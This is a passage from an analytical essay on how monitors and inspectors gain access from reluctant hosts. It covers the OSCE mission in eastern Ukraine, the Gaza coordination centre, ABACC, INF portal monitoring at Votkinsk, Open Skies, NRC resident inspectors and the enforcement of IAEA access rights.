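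Russian citizens also served as monitors. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that colleagues suspected many of the Russians of spying, and that some interviewees suspected other nationalities of passing on information too. Härtel and colleagues see an advantage in the Russian presence because it made the mission more legitimate to the armed groups, which helped it work in their territory.

### Why a falling count of refusals can mislead

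The mission's mandate required it to report every restriction on its movement, and it published detailed counts. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) gives the counts for 2020. They include denials, long delays, conditions such as requiring an escort, and gunfire at drones, but exclude jamming and routine restrictions due to mines.

| 2020 | Patrols in eastern Ukraine | Restrictions in government-controlled areas | Restrictions in areas outside government control | All restrictions |
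|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 6,926 | 22 | 630 | 655 |
| July–December | 5,112 | 11 | 179 | 193 |

More than nine in ten restrictions happened on the side the armed groups held. The totals include a few shootings at drones between the two sides' positions. The OSCE gives the first total as 659 elsewhere in the same document, but the difference does not affect this pattern.

The mission warned against reading the fall from 655 to 193 as an improvement. During the pandemic it sent some monitors home and ran fewer patrols, and in March the armed groups had begun to turn patrols back at the line. But fewer patrols can explain only part of the drop. In areas outside government control, the number of patrols fell by about a fifth, from 2,770 to 2,198, while restrictions fell by almost three-quarters.

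The rest seems largely due to where the patrols went. They stayed closer to the line and made fewer trips to places where they had usually been refused access. In the first half of the year, the mission recorded 108 restrictions at a checkpoint near Verkhnoshyrokivske, on the way to the south of Donetsk region. The checkpoint remained closed throughout the second half, and the mission recorded only three restrictions there, all in early July. About 61% of the patrols that did go to the southern part of the region outside government control met a restriction.

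A host can reduce the number of recorded refusals by closing a road so completely that monitors stop trying to use it. The share of attempts that fail is a better measure, but it also misses the trips nobody attempts. A list of places that monitors have not seen for a month or more would be harder for the host to manipulate.

The count rose again in 2021, to 851, according to the mission's annual figures, as reported by the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV (2022). That October, a crowd gathered outside the monitors' hotel in the city of Donetsk, and no patrols went in or out for security reasons. Patrols resumed on 24 October, the day after the gathering ended, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE observers elaborate on blocking of patrolling in occupied Donetsk* (2021). A daily tally of checkpoint refusals would show little of this, because patrols that couldn't leave the hotel never reached a checkpoint.

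### The border and the witnesses

The most important gap in monitoring was at the border with Russia. The Ukrainian government had lost control of about 400 kilometres of it, where troops, weapons and money could cross. The first Minsk agreement provided for border monitoring, but the second did not. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points until 2021 and had trouble getting proper access even to those.

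The Special Monitoring Mission could still visit border areas from the Ukrainian side. In the second half of 2020, it faced restrictions on four of 105 visits in Donetsk region and 32 of 55 in Luhansk region. It also wanted small bases near the border so patrols could spend the short winter days observing instead of driving, but those in control would not give the security assurances it needed. The mission concluded that its work there was not comprehensive and independent monitoring.

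Guards rarely gave a reason that monitors could check. They cited an operation, an exercise, demining or "orders from superiors". On 11 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, a guard near Novoazovsk cited such orders to a patrol heading for the border, while civilian traffic went through the same checkpoint. OSCE's *Daily Report 6/2022* (2022) records the incident and repeats that all signatories of the Minsk agreements had accepted the mission's right to safe and secure access.

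Civilians in areas outside government control also declined to give the mission information nine times in the second half of 2020. Five of these refusals were at medical facilities, where monitors were trying to confirm casualties and staff said they needed permission from those in control. The patrol had reached the facility each time, so a record of its movements alone would have looked like successful access.

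Some of the limits applied on both sides of the line. Each side laid mines and was slow to clear them. After an explosion killed a member of a patrol in April 2017, the mission confined its vehicles to paved roads. The rule was sensible for safety, but both hosts then knew that monitors would stay off mined or unpaved tracks.

### What drones, cameras and satellites recovered

The mission's long-range drones were the only means of watching areas that patrols could not reach, such as the border, for long periods by day and night. The Minsk agreements explicitly supported their use. Even so, in the second half of 2020 the OSCE recorded jamming or probable jamming of the satellite navigation signal on 98 of 141 long-range flights, or about 70%. It also recorded 201 cases of probable jamming in 1,462 flights by smaller drones.

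The blame for interference with drones is less one-sided than at the checkpoints. A jammer can be many kilometres from the aircraft, so the mission could not say which side had operated it. Of the 17 times its small drones were shot at, nine were in government-controlled areas and eight were outside them. The mission lost control of six small drones in those months and never recovered four. It attributed three of the losses to probable jamming, two of them over government-controlled areas, and the other three to technical failure. Signal interference grew worse in 2021, when the mission counted 2,386 cases.

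The drones still found a great deal. The daily report of 12 January 2022 lists 67 tanks in two training areas outside government control, where the withdrawal terms did not allow them. Small drones had spotted 61 of them and a ground patrol the other six. But on 11 January the mission lost a small drone near Lozove, in Donetsk region, after probable jamming on four flights over the same area.

Fixed cameras operated at night, when patrols did not go out. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, they registered up to a third of the ceasefire violations the mission recorded in 2020 and 2021. But cameras need sites, power and repairs. Of the 27 cameras in late 2020, 19 were on government-controlled land, four were outside it and four were in between. There were so few outside government control because those in control there would not help to install more. Gunfire damaged a camera near Petrivske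 in June 2020, and nobody would guarantee a repair crew's safety. The mission's camera there was still out of action in January 2022.

Satellite images were the hardest for a host to obstruct because collecting them did not require ground access. The mission could use them to follow gradual changes in military positions and some of the traffic across the border, but they could not replace interviews or show who had given an order. The mission also struggled to store and analyse the volume of material its instruments produced. GCSP's *Enabling Peace* (2026), a study by a Geneva security policy centre, examines how technology could help monitor a new ceasefire along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. It likewise treats technology as a complement to other means.

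Cameras and patrols recorded most where access was best, so a simple count of violations by area would partly reflect the monitors' movements. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think the restrictions led to an overemphasis on areas under Ukrainian control. Anyone comparing the two sides had to adjust for this, and the mission's published figures on patrols and refusals made a rough adjustment possible.

### The Joint Centre and the question of blame

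The Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination worked beside the mission. Its staff included Ukrainian and Russian military officers, so it resembled the Korean Military Armistice Commission more than a group of neutrals. When a guard stopped a patrol, the monitors could ask both sets of officers to resolve the problem. The centre also arranged security guarantees for repair crews and coordinated mine clearance.

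The Russian officers, whose presence had made the centre a joint body, left on 18 December 2017. The mission kept working with the Ukrainian side every day, but this was of limited use in the areas where almost all the restrictions occurred. Three years later, the OSCE was still reporting that the departure had slowed repairs and demining and affected the handling of blocked patrols. In January 2022, four years after the Russian officers left, monitors saw members of the armed groups wearing armbands with the centre's initials.

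The centre had given the monitors someone to call who could give orders to soldiers on the other side, or at least pass on a request with some authority. Unlike a deadlock, this loss left them without that contact. A mission that depends on its hosts' permission needs such a contact, even a partisan one.

Neither body was responsible for assigning blame. The mission could establish facts, but its mandate did not cover attribution, meaning a finding on which side had broken the ceasefire. In January 2022, for example, the mission reported 17 craters in a field near a government-controlled village. It attributed ten to probable mortar rounds and seven to artillery rounds fired from the east-south-east. A reader with a map could infer which side had fired the artillery, but the mission did not say. Even if it had, the agreements provided no penalty.

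In *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, Verjee (2022) counts the inability to attribute responsibility among the mission's main limitations. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report his view that naming the side at fault would probably have made the monitors' work harder but might have shown the parties that violations had consequences. Monitors who must return to the same checkpoint have reason to be careful about accusing the people who guard it.

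The mission stopped work when Russia invaded in February 2022, and Russia then voted against extending its mandate. Because an extension required consensus, Russia could end the mission alone, even though it was the state whose conduct most needed monitoring. The withdrawal was chaotic. Shelling killed one local staff member in Kharkiv, and Russian-backed forces detained several others, some of whom were still in custody more than 500 days later.

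### Gaza: a coordination centre on the host's territory

The Civil-Military Coordination Center for Gaza is weaker than the other bodies because it has no teams with a right to inspect, though it can watch drone footage and receive reports. The United States opened it in October 2025, after brokering a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, to monitor the truce and coordinate aid. American troops work there with Israeli officers and soldiers and diplomats from other countries. It is in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, and the United States planned to keep its troops out of Gaza.

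Israel controls the land the centre stands on and much of the territory it monitors. The ceasefire left Israeli forces in 53% of Gaza, behind a boundary called the Yellow Line. After talks on disarming Hamas stalled, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army to occupy 70%, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF launches rare Gaza operation beyond Yellow Line, orders civilians out* (2026).

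In August 2026 Israel was considering expelling British officials, and possibly German and Italian ones, from the Gaza coordination centre because their countries had increasingly criticised its policies in the Palestinian territories, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel May Expel UK Officials From Gaza Coordination Center*, which relayed a Financial Times report. By 28 August Britain was protesting that its removal would harm peace efforts, according to Eichner (2026), in *Britain*, a bulletin on the Israeli news site ynet.

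Eritrea had also removed monitors by nationality, but the reason reported in Israel's case is more troubling for oversight. If a government can lose its seat at the centre because of what it says elsewhere, other governments have a reason to say less, even if the host never censors the centre's reports.

On 18 November, with the truce under strain, Israel's army began an operation beyond the Yellow Line in central Gaza and told residents of three areas to leave. Palestinian media said tanks had advanced there for the first time since the ceasefire. The centre's staff had no means of their own to go and observe such an operation, however much they knew about it.

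### Did restricted missions still help?

There is a reasonable case that these missions helped. Härtel and colleagues concluded that the mission in Ukraine contributed to de-escalation in its first five years, despite Russian sabotage and a lack of resources. They credit its large and continuous presence, better reporting and improving technology. More generally, *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes.

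Much of the mission's practical help came from work that was not anticipated in its original mandate. Monitors arranged short local truces, known as "windows of silence", so that crews could repair pipes and power lines or aid could get through. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025) is about these truces. One truce let technicians reach the Donetsk Filtration Station, a waterworks between the two armies. The mission was still helping to keep the station running in January 2022.

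The monitors also documented more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021. Anyone can use these records to look up where the firing was heaviest in a given week, though the monitors saw one side of the line better than the other. The Vietnamese commission's 1962 report is similarly useful because it recorded the South's refusals as well as the violations.

These benefits are hard to attribute to the monitors, because armies that have already decided to fire less may also be more willing to let monitors stay. Eritrea and Ethiopia offer a rough comparison. After the UN left in 2008, they remained hostile and clashed at the border, but they did not return to full-scale war, and they made peace in 2018. The monitors may have helped in the early years, but the truce evidently no longer depended on them by the time they left.

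Friedrich and Mackiewicz are more critical of the mission in Ukraine. They grant that it fulfilled its mandate, but argue that it inadvertently stabilised a violent status quo and substituted for a political process that never moved forward. States responded to failures by adding monitors, which let them feel they were acting. If a future mission could not reach the relevant areas, including the Russian border, Friedrich and Mackiewicz would consider that a possible reason not to send it.

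Both assessments could be right, because calming an incident and verifying a claim require different kinds of cooperation from the host. A local truce at a waterworks takes only a few hours of cooperation and protects water that people on both sides of the line drink. Access to the border would have exposed the weapons and troops that Russia denied sending, so the armed groups had a strong reason to keep the road closed.

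## Which joint inspection arrangements did secure access, and how?

American inspectors at Votkinsk and Argentine inspectors in Brazil could usually get the evidence they came for, although neither group could move around freely. The Americans lived beside a missile factory for 21 years, starting in 1988, when Votkinsk was a closed city. They had less freedom of movement than the monitors in eastern Ukraine. The Argentine inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant on a Brazilian naval base without warning.

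The Open Skies Treaty and the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants also secured access, by different means. The resident inspectors have the strongest access rights of the four arrangements, although they work for a single national agency rather than a joint body.

### Brazil and Argentina

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina each had a uranium enrichment plant, and many outsiders feared that one or both would build a bomb. The two governments began by showing each other the plants in 1987. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) calls it the world's only bilateral agency for nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

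Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of ABACC's four commissioners, and the top job alternates between the countries every year. *Afternoon Session*, a transcript from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, records Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the agency, explaining its methods to an Israeli audience in the mid-1990s. ABACC then had about 70 inspectors, who kept their jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries and served when the agency called them. Each country's inspectors checked the other's plants. A team usually paired a safeguards specialist, who checked the accounting records, with an engineer who knew that type of plant and might notice a change in its design.

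Before an unannounced inspection of the plant on the naval base, ABACC's Argentine planning officer told Marzo, his Brazilian counterpart, that it would take place within about four weeks, and then arranged it without him. Two Argentines flew to Rio de Janeiro, for which they needed no visa, and spent half a day preparing. They then flew to São Paulo, drove for an hour and announced themselves at the gate, where the operator had a list of people authorised to make such visits. The operator could delay them for two hours at most. An inspector from Brazil's own nuclear authority joined them if he arrived in time, but they could go ahead without him.

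Inside, the inspectors measured nuclear material, compared it with the plant's records and took samples. They also closed containers with metal seals. Before each seal left headquarters in Rio, staff gave it a unique internal "fingerprint" and photographed the fingerprint. An inspector later broke the seal and carried it back to headquarters, where staff cut it open and compared the fingerprint with the photograph. A host could still break a seal, but it would struggle to replace one unnoticed. Samples from Brazil went to Argentine laboratories and vice versa, so the host did not analyse its own material. The inspectors wrote their report at headquarters, where other staff checked whether the quantities added up.

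ABACC's camera surveillance was weak at first because it had little money or experience. It used $400,000 in equipment funding from the US Department of Energy to set up its first surveillance system, at the Brazilian enrichment plant. By 2019 it had new cameras at two Argentine power reactors and could check some of its surveillance equipment remotely.

The IAEA has inspected the same plants since 1994, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. The agreement's preamble (ABACC, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*) expresses a wish to avoid unnecessary duplication. But the two agencies also have to reach independent conclusions, and Marzo found the two aims hard to reconcile. Each agency put its own seal on the same container. Five or six inspectors could end up in a tiny laboratory holding a few kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's staff would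 not use ABACC's measuring instruments until the ones they had brought from Vienna broke.

The IAEA had a point, since the host's government half-owned the instruments on offer. The two agencies later shared equipment. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto, 2008) lists cameras and other equipment that both used at several plants, with the data authenticated so that each could draw its own conclusions. Authentication lets an agency check that nobody has altered a recording, so the camera's ownership matters less.

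### A refusal, and a row about panels

Marzo described one operator who refused to give ABACC's inspectors information they had asked for. The inspectors reported that they could conclude nothing about the plant. ABACC's secretary general faxed the four commissioners, one of whom worked in the foreign ministry of the country concerned. He told his minister, the minister told the president, and the president ordered the operator's superiors to cooperate. ABACC had the information a week later. By contrast, Marzo said, the IAEA has to take such problems to a board that might not meet for three months, and resolving one that way took years. The IAEA's disputes with North Korea and Iran have gone on for decades.

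This account comes from an insider who described a single case and did not name the country. The mechanism is still plausible, because while the operator wanted to protect its secrets, the foreign ministry had a seat on the commission and cared more about the neighbour's trust.

Much of ABACC's access depended on this goodwill. When asked whether ABACC could follow up a suspicious press report, Marzo said he could not point to a provision giving it the right, but was sure it would get in. He expected both countries to refuse the IAEA a visit to a factory that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because no nuclear material went there. He said he did not know what would happen if relations went bad.

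The best-known dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA. In April 2004, Brazil barred IAEA inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge parts at a new enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil said its design was up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors would copy it. It offered tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and on the surrounding area. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours would not be enough to cover the secret parts before inspectors came in.

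Brazil gave inspectors partial access by hiding some components behind permanent panels. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that inspectors saw the pipes and valves in October 2004 and that the IAEA then accepted an inspection deal. TerraDaily quoted the head of Brazil's nuclear commission as saying that the country's older pilot plant had the same panels and that inspectors had not objected to them.

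Inspection under agreed limits of this kind, which protect the host's secrets but still let inspectors answer their question, is called *managed access*. At Resende, inspectors needed to know whether Brazil was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the level it had declared. Most of the evidence for that is in the material itself and in how the pipes connect the machines. But because the panels hide the centrifuges, inspectors will find it harder to estimate how fast the plant could make bomb material if Brazil ever expelled them.

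### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and canisters, and left the plant in similar railcars. But the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history.

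The Americans therefore had to check whether a railcar leaving the factory contained a missile with the wrong dimensions. They could do this without entering the plant, which the treaty did not allow. Up to 30 inspectors could live outside and watch the exits day and night for as long as 13 years. The first 24 arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day that 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

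The inspection rules in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* required everything large to leave through one gate, with at most one road and one railway line. Sensors covered up to two smaller exits. The host had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate, and the inspectors then followed one of three procedures.

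- If a vehicle was too small or too light, they let it go after weighing or measuring it.
- If it was large enough but the host declared that it held no missile, they could look inside. The host had to prove that any large covered object was something else.
- If the host declared a missile, they could measure and weigh the canister and scan it with an imaging machine. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the missile where it lay.

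An escort from the host country watched and countersigned the measurements. Each month the team leader wrote a factual report in English and Russian on the declared missiles that had left, with measurements and photographs. The host could add written comments but had no right to delete anything. Both sides signed the report, and each kept a copy. The inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they had learned, and the host had no say in that decision.

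At Magna, Utah, about 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Soviet inspectors checked large cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, since anything shorter than 3.68 metres could not be a Pershing II first stage. The plant no longer made these motors, so the main value of inspecting it was reciprocity. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, and the American commanders flew there to hear about problems first-hand.

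Life at Votkinsk was confined. An American nurse who worked there from 1991 recalled 30 people in a compound of about two and a half acres, who had to ask a day ahead to go out and were often refused. This mattered little for the inspection because the factory had to send the missiles it sold to the army out through the gate, so the evidence came to the inspectors. Border patrols, by contrast, have to travel to what they monitor, and a host that controls the roads can keep them away.

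The treaty also provided for short-notice visits to other missile sites. The host supplied the transport, as the two commands had in Korea, but it had to meet deadlines. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice and did not have to name the site until after they had landed. Within an hour of the time set for naming it, the host had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving, and within nine hours it had to get the inspectors to the site. Inspectors could bring their own measuring equipment, which escorts examined on arrival. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. The escorts took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side got a print.

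### The 1990 dispute over the scanner

The Americans did not consider their monitoring at Votkinsk complete without CargoScan, an X-ray imaging system. It took almost two years to bring into use because Soviet officials had to approve its documents, safety tests and operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on the equipment, but two months later Soviet officials raised new concerns about X-ray safety and the storage of magnetic tapes.

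On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let it be scanned. By agreement, it waited under constant watch in a building inside the American compound while the two governments talked. On 9 March the plant announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights. According to FAS, he had the railcar photographed and the canister opened for a visual check. Two more missile railcars left the same day after only manual measurement.

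James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. It was working by the end of the month.

The dispute shows the value of having several ways to check the same thing. The Americans lost one instrument for about four weeks but still had the right to open a canister. They could not tell what was in the other two railcars from tape measurements, because the banned and permitted missiles had such similar canisters.

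Scanning every canister was more reliable than opening a few. If 80 canisters left in a year and four held banned missiles, opening eight at random would find at least one of the four only about 35% of the time. With a small fixed quota of inspections, the host could also count how many were left and wait until they ran out to ship a banned missile, as in von Stengel's game. The scanner prevented this because it could check every missile that left.

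### Open Skies: flying in the host's aircraft

The Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed in 1992, let its members fly over and photograph each other's territory. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. During the negotiations, Moscow feared that visiting aircraft would carry hidden spying equipment, so the treaty let a host country require observers to use an aircraft it supplied. This looks like a serious weakness, because the host could supply a plane with a bad camera or a pilot who strayed from the route.

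The observers gave at least 72 hours' notice before arriving. The host had 24 hours to reply and say whose aircraft would make the flight. After landing, the observers submitted a flight plan with a route of their own choosing, up to a maximum distance. The host had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It could object on grounds such as flight safety but could not close an area to protect military secrets. The flight took place at least 24 hours after the observers submitted the plan and had to finish within 96 hours of their arrival.

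The treaty limited what the host could gain from owning the plane. Before an aircraft and its sensors entered service, other members could send experts to examine them and test the picture quality over targets on the ground. This certification ensured that the cameras could show details of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, but no finer. Observers could inspect a supplied aircraft before the flight, ask for a demonstration of its sensors and send their own people on board to watch the crew, which would have made it hard to hide a faulty camera or a detour.

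After the flight, one side kept the original images and the other received a copy. Any other member could buy a copy. Neither side could therefore alter the images without the other noticing, nor could the host deny what they showed without the observers noticing. Members without good satellites got images that they could show in public and that the other side had already accepted as genuine.

The rules did less to limit advance warning. A host had about four days between the first notice and take-off and knew the exact route for the last day, which was enough time to move vehicles under a roof. Open Skies was better suited to observing airfields, bases and large concentrations of troops. Members flew more than 1,500 missions.

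### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site normally has at least two inspectors. A company needs a licence to run a reactor, and admitting inspectors is one of the conditions, so they do not depend on an invitation.

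Federal regulations require the company to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and passed the usual security and radiation checks. The company must also provide a rent-free office with visual and acoustic privacy. It must ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the plant, unless the inspector asks them to.

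An inspector can therefore walk into the control room at three in the morning and see how the night shift is working. On an ordinary day the resident inspectors read the operators' logs and the plant workers' fault reports, attend planning meetings, and watch tests and repairs. Specialists from regional offices join them for particular subjects. The inspectors discuss their findings with the plant's managers. The NRC then issues a report, usually every quarter, and publishes it without security-related or proprietary details. The plants pay for most of this through fees, but this gives them no control over access, because the fees are compulsory and the NRC decides where its inspectors go.

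Someone who spends years among the same engineers may start to see problems as they do, or avoid awkward questions to keep the peace. This is known as *capture*. The NRC's main precaution has been to rotate inspectors, with a limit of seven years at one site. Inspectors also may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and supervisors visit to check on their objectivity. A drawback of rotation is that a new inspector needs time to learn which noises at the site are normal.

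Permanent access did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years and the NRC had information about the acid deposits, but it had not connected the warning signs. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision to let the reactor run past the NRC's proposed date for an inspection shutdown. The company had also given the NRC misleading information. The inspectors could look at almost anything, but they still had to recognise what mattered, and their superiors had to be willing to act.

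### What the four have in common

| Arrangement | Reciprocal? | Main question | Limit on the host's delay | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Yes | Has nuclear material gone missing? | Two hours, at the enrichment plant | ABACC, which sends accounting data to both governments and the IAEA |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Is there a banned missile in this vehicle? | Nine hours to reach a named site | Each side, in signed copies |
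| Open Skies | Yes | What is visible along this route? | Flight over within 96 hours of arrival | Both sides, with copies for other members |
| NRC | No | Is the plant safe and within its licence? | Only the usual safety and security checks | The NRC, which publishes most of it |

Reciprocity helped secure access in three of the four arrangements. A government that turned inspectors away could expect its own inspectors to be turned away on their next visit, and one that made unreasonable demands would have to meet the same demands at home. This works only if both sides have something comparable to inspect. Dunlap doubts that ABACC's model would suit the Middle East or Korea, where one rival has nuclear weapons and the other does not. The NRC doesn't need reciprocity because it can shut down the plant.

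Sovereign hosts agreed to inspections more readily when the inspectors had a narrow question to answer. The Soviet Union could admit Americans to Votkinsk because they would learn the length of a missile stage but little about how to build one. The NRC is again the exception. Its question is very broad, so it needs broad access, which few states would grant to a rival.

Only some of these arrangements kept people on site continuously. The NRC and the INF gates did, but ABACC relies on seals and cameras between visits, and Open Skies had only occasional flights. Continuous presence is most useful when the evidence can be seen only briefly, such as a railcar passing a gate or a mistake on the night shift. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI chips, with ongoing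 physical access for inspectors.

All four arrangements let inspectors use instruments they had supplied or checked, and all four limited how long the host could make them wait. The time limit gets less attention, but it may explain much of the difference from the truce missions. An operator who keeps an ABACC inspector waiting more than two hours is in breach, whereas in Ukraine a guard could cite "orders from superiors" and keep a road closed for months, and no rule treated the delay as a refusal.

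These arrangements secured access partly because the hosts were mostly willing, as well as because of the rules. Brazil and Argentina had opened secret plants to each other before they created ABACC. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of its directors, told Dunlap that trust had grown first between engineers and then spread to political leaders. The same two-hour rule might have achieved little in eastern Ukraine, where the armed groups had weapons to hide.

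### What became of the two treaties

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, although a later treaty kept American monitors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant until 2009. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. The accusation rested on American intelligence, including *national technical means* (a state's own satellites and sensors). The monitors had left Votkinsk by then, and they would probably not have found the missile anyway, because the plant made ballistic missiles.

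Russia denied the charge, and in January 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister to foreign military officers. The United States did not attend, arguing that a static display could not prove the missile's range. The Americans would have learned little by attending, because Russia had chosen the exhibit. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*, either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

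The gap in the inspections, which had expired and had never covered the right factory, at most partly explains this. The two governments had met since 2014 to discuss the missile, and they could have agreed to new visits if both had wanted to. In 1990 they settled the scanner dispute within a month because both wanted to keep the treaty and sign others, but by 2019 neither was willing to give up much to keep it.

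Open Skies declined while its flights continued. Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and closed a strip along the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia to flights. In 2019 it refused part of a route over a large military exercise. The United States left in November 2020, although several European allies wanted it to stay, and Russia left in December 2021. The other members still conduct flights, but the two countries with the most reason to watch each other no longer take part.

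ABACC has outlasted the INF Treaty and, unlike Open Skies, has lost no members. In 2020 it faced a mild version of the test Marzo had wondered about, when the presidents of Brazil and Argentina were openly hostile to each other and did not hold their first talks until the end of November. The pandemic also made travel difficult, but ABACC still carried out 114 inspections that year. Its inspectors have not yet had to work during a crisis in which either government had something to hide.

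## Can access rights in treaties and mandates be enforced?

Iran has a legal duty to let the IAEA verify its nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency still could not say where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, because Iran had kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Inspectors cannot force their way in, but they can report a refusal to governments, which then decide whether to act.

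### From request to penalty

The IAEA has an unusually complete procedure for dealing with a refusal, and different people decide at different steps.

| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agency's director general and inspectors | They may not know that a site exists |
| Entry | The host state | The host can refuse, delay or set conditions |
| Formal finding | The agency's board of 35 states, by majority vote | Members may prefer to keep talking |
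| Referral | The board again | It can postpone its report |
| Penalty | The UN Security Council, with at least nine of 15 votes | Any of the five permanent members can veto it |
| Carrying out the penalty | Individual states | They can decline to apply it |

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board does not have to show that the state is building a bomb. A state therefore cannot avoid a referral just by keeping inspectors from the evidence.

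The board can delay reporting a breach, however. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Reporting the breach required a second resolution, which the board did not pass until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but an opinion column, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), counts three occasions on which the board delayed doing so.

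Russia and China voted against the referral, and either could veto a new penalty in the Security Council. They could not stop the council from discussing Iran, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reported that the council adopted its agenda on 27 October by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions.

The 2015 nuclear deal tried to get around this problem. It suspended earlier UN sanctions on Iran, and any party to the deal could bring them back unless the council voted to keep them suspended. Vetoing that vote would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. China and Russia say that this had no legal effect. They also reject the legitimacy of the committee that oversees the sanctions, which has effectively blocked its work, according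 to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The voting rule let a single party restore the sanctions but could not make every state enforce them.

### What a mission's agreement leaves to the host

Peacekeeping missions have a much less formal procedure. Their access rights are mostly set out in a *status-of-forces agreement*, a contract between the UN and the host government about the mission's legal position. The UN's 1990 model text grants freedom of movement throughout the country, but calls for the mission to coordinate with the government on large movements through airports and on public roads and railways. It sets no time limit for this coordination.

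Campbell and Matanock, in *Weapons of the Weak State*, describe the UN's agreements with governments after civil wars as *incomplete contracts*, which leave some questions for the parties to settle later. The party with the *residual rights of control* decides those questions. The idea comes from the economics of firms, where the owner of a machine decides how to use it in any situation the contract does not mention. A host state has these rights because it controls the territory, and its UN membership strengthens its position. An AI company has a similar advantage over its assessors.

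Hosts can then use ordinary paperwork to influence what a mission does, where it works, whom it hires and when it leaves. Campbell and Matanock tested whether this argument is plausible on 35 UN interventions between 2000 and 2020. The exceptions are transitional administrations, such as the one in Kosovo, where the UN temporarily governed the territory and held the residual rights itself. The UN has not set up a new one since 2000.

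The recorded breaches of status-of-forces agreements mostly concern these practical matters. A later Stimson Center study, based on interviews about six missions, lists visa delays, improper taxes and fines, and restrictions on movement among the main obstacles.

In Darfur, Sudan delayed or refused visas for the mission's civilian staff, particularly those who worked on human rights. In 2015 it held containers of the mission's food at Port Sudan for months. In South Sudan, the army shot down a UN helicopter in December 2012, killing its four Russian crew. The mission then sought safety assurances from the army for its flights. This was a sensible precaution, but it let the army stop a flight by withholding the assurance. The UN secretary-general's regular reports on South Sudan record such refusals as violations of the agreement.

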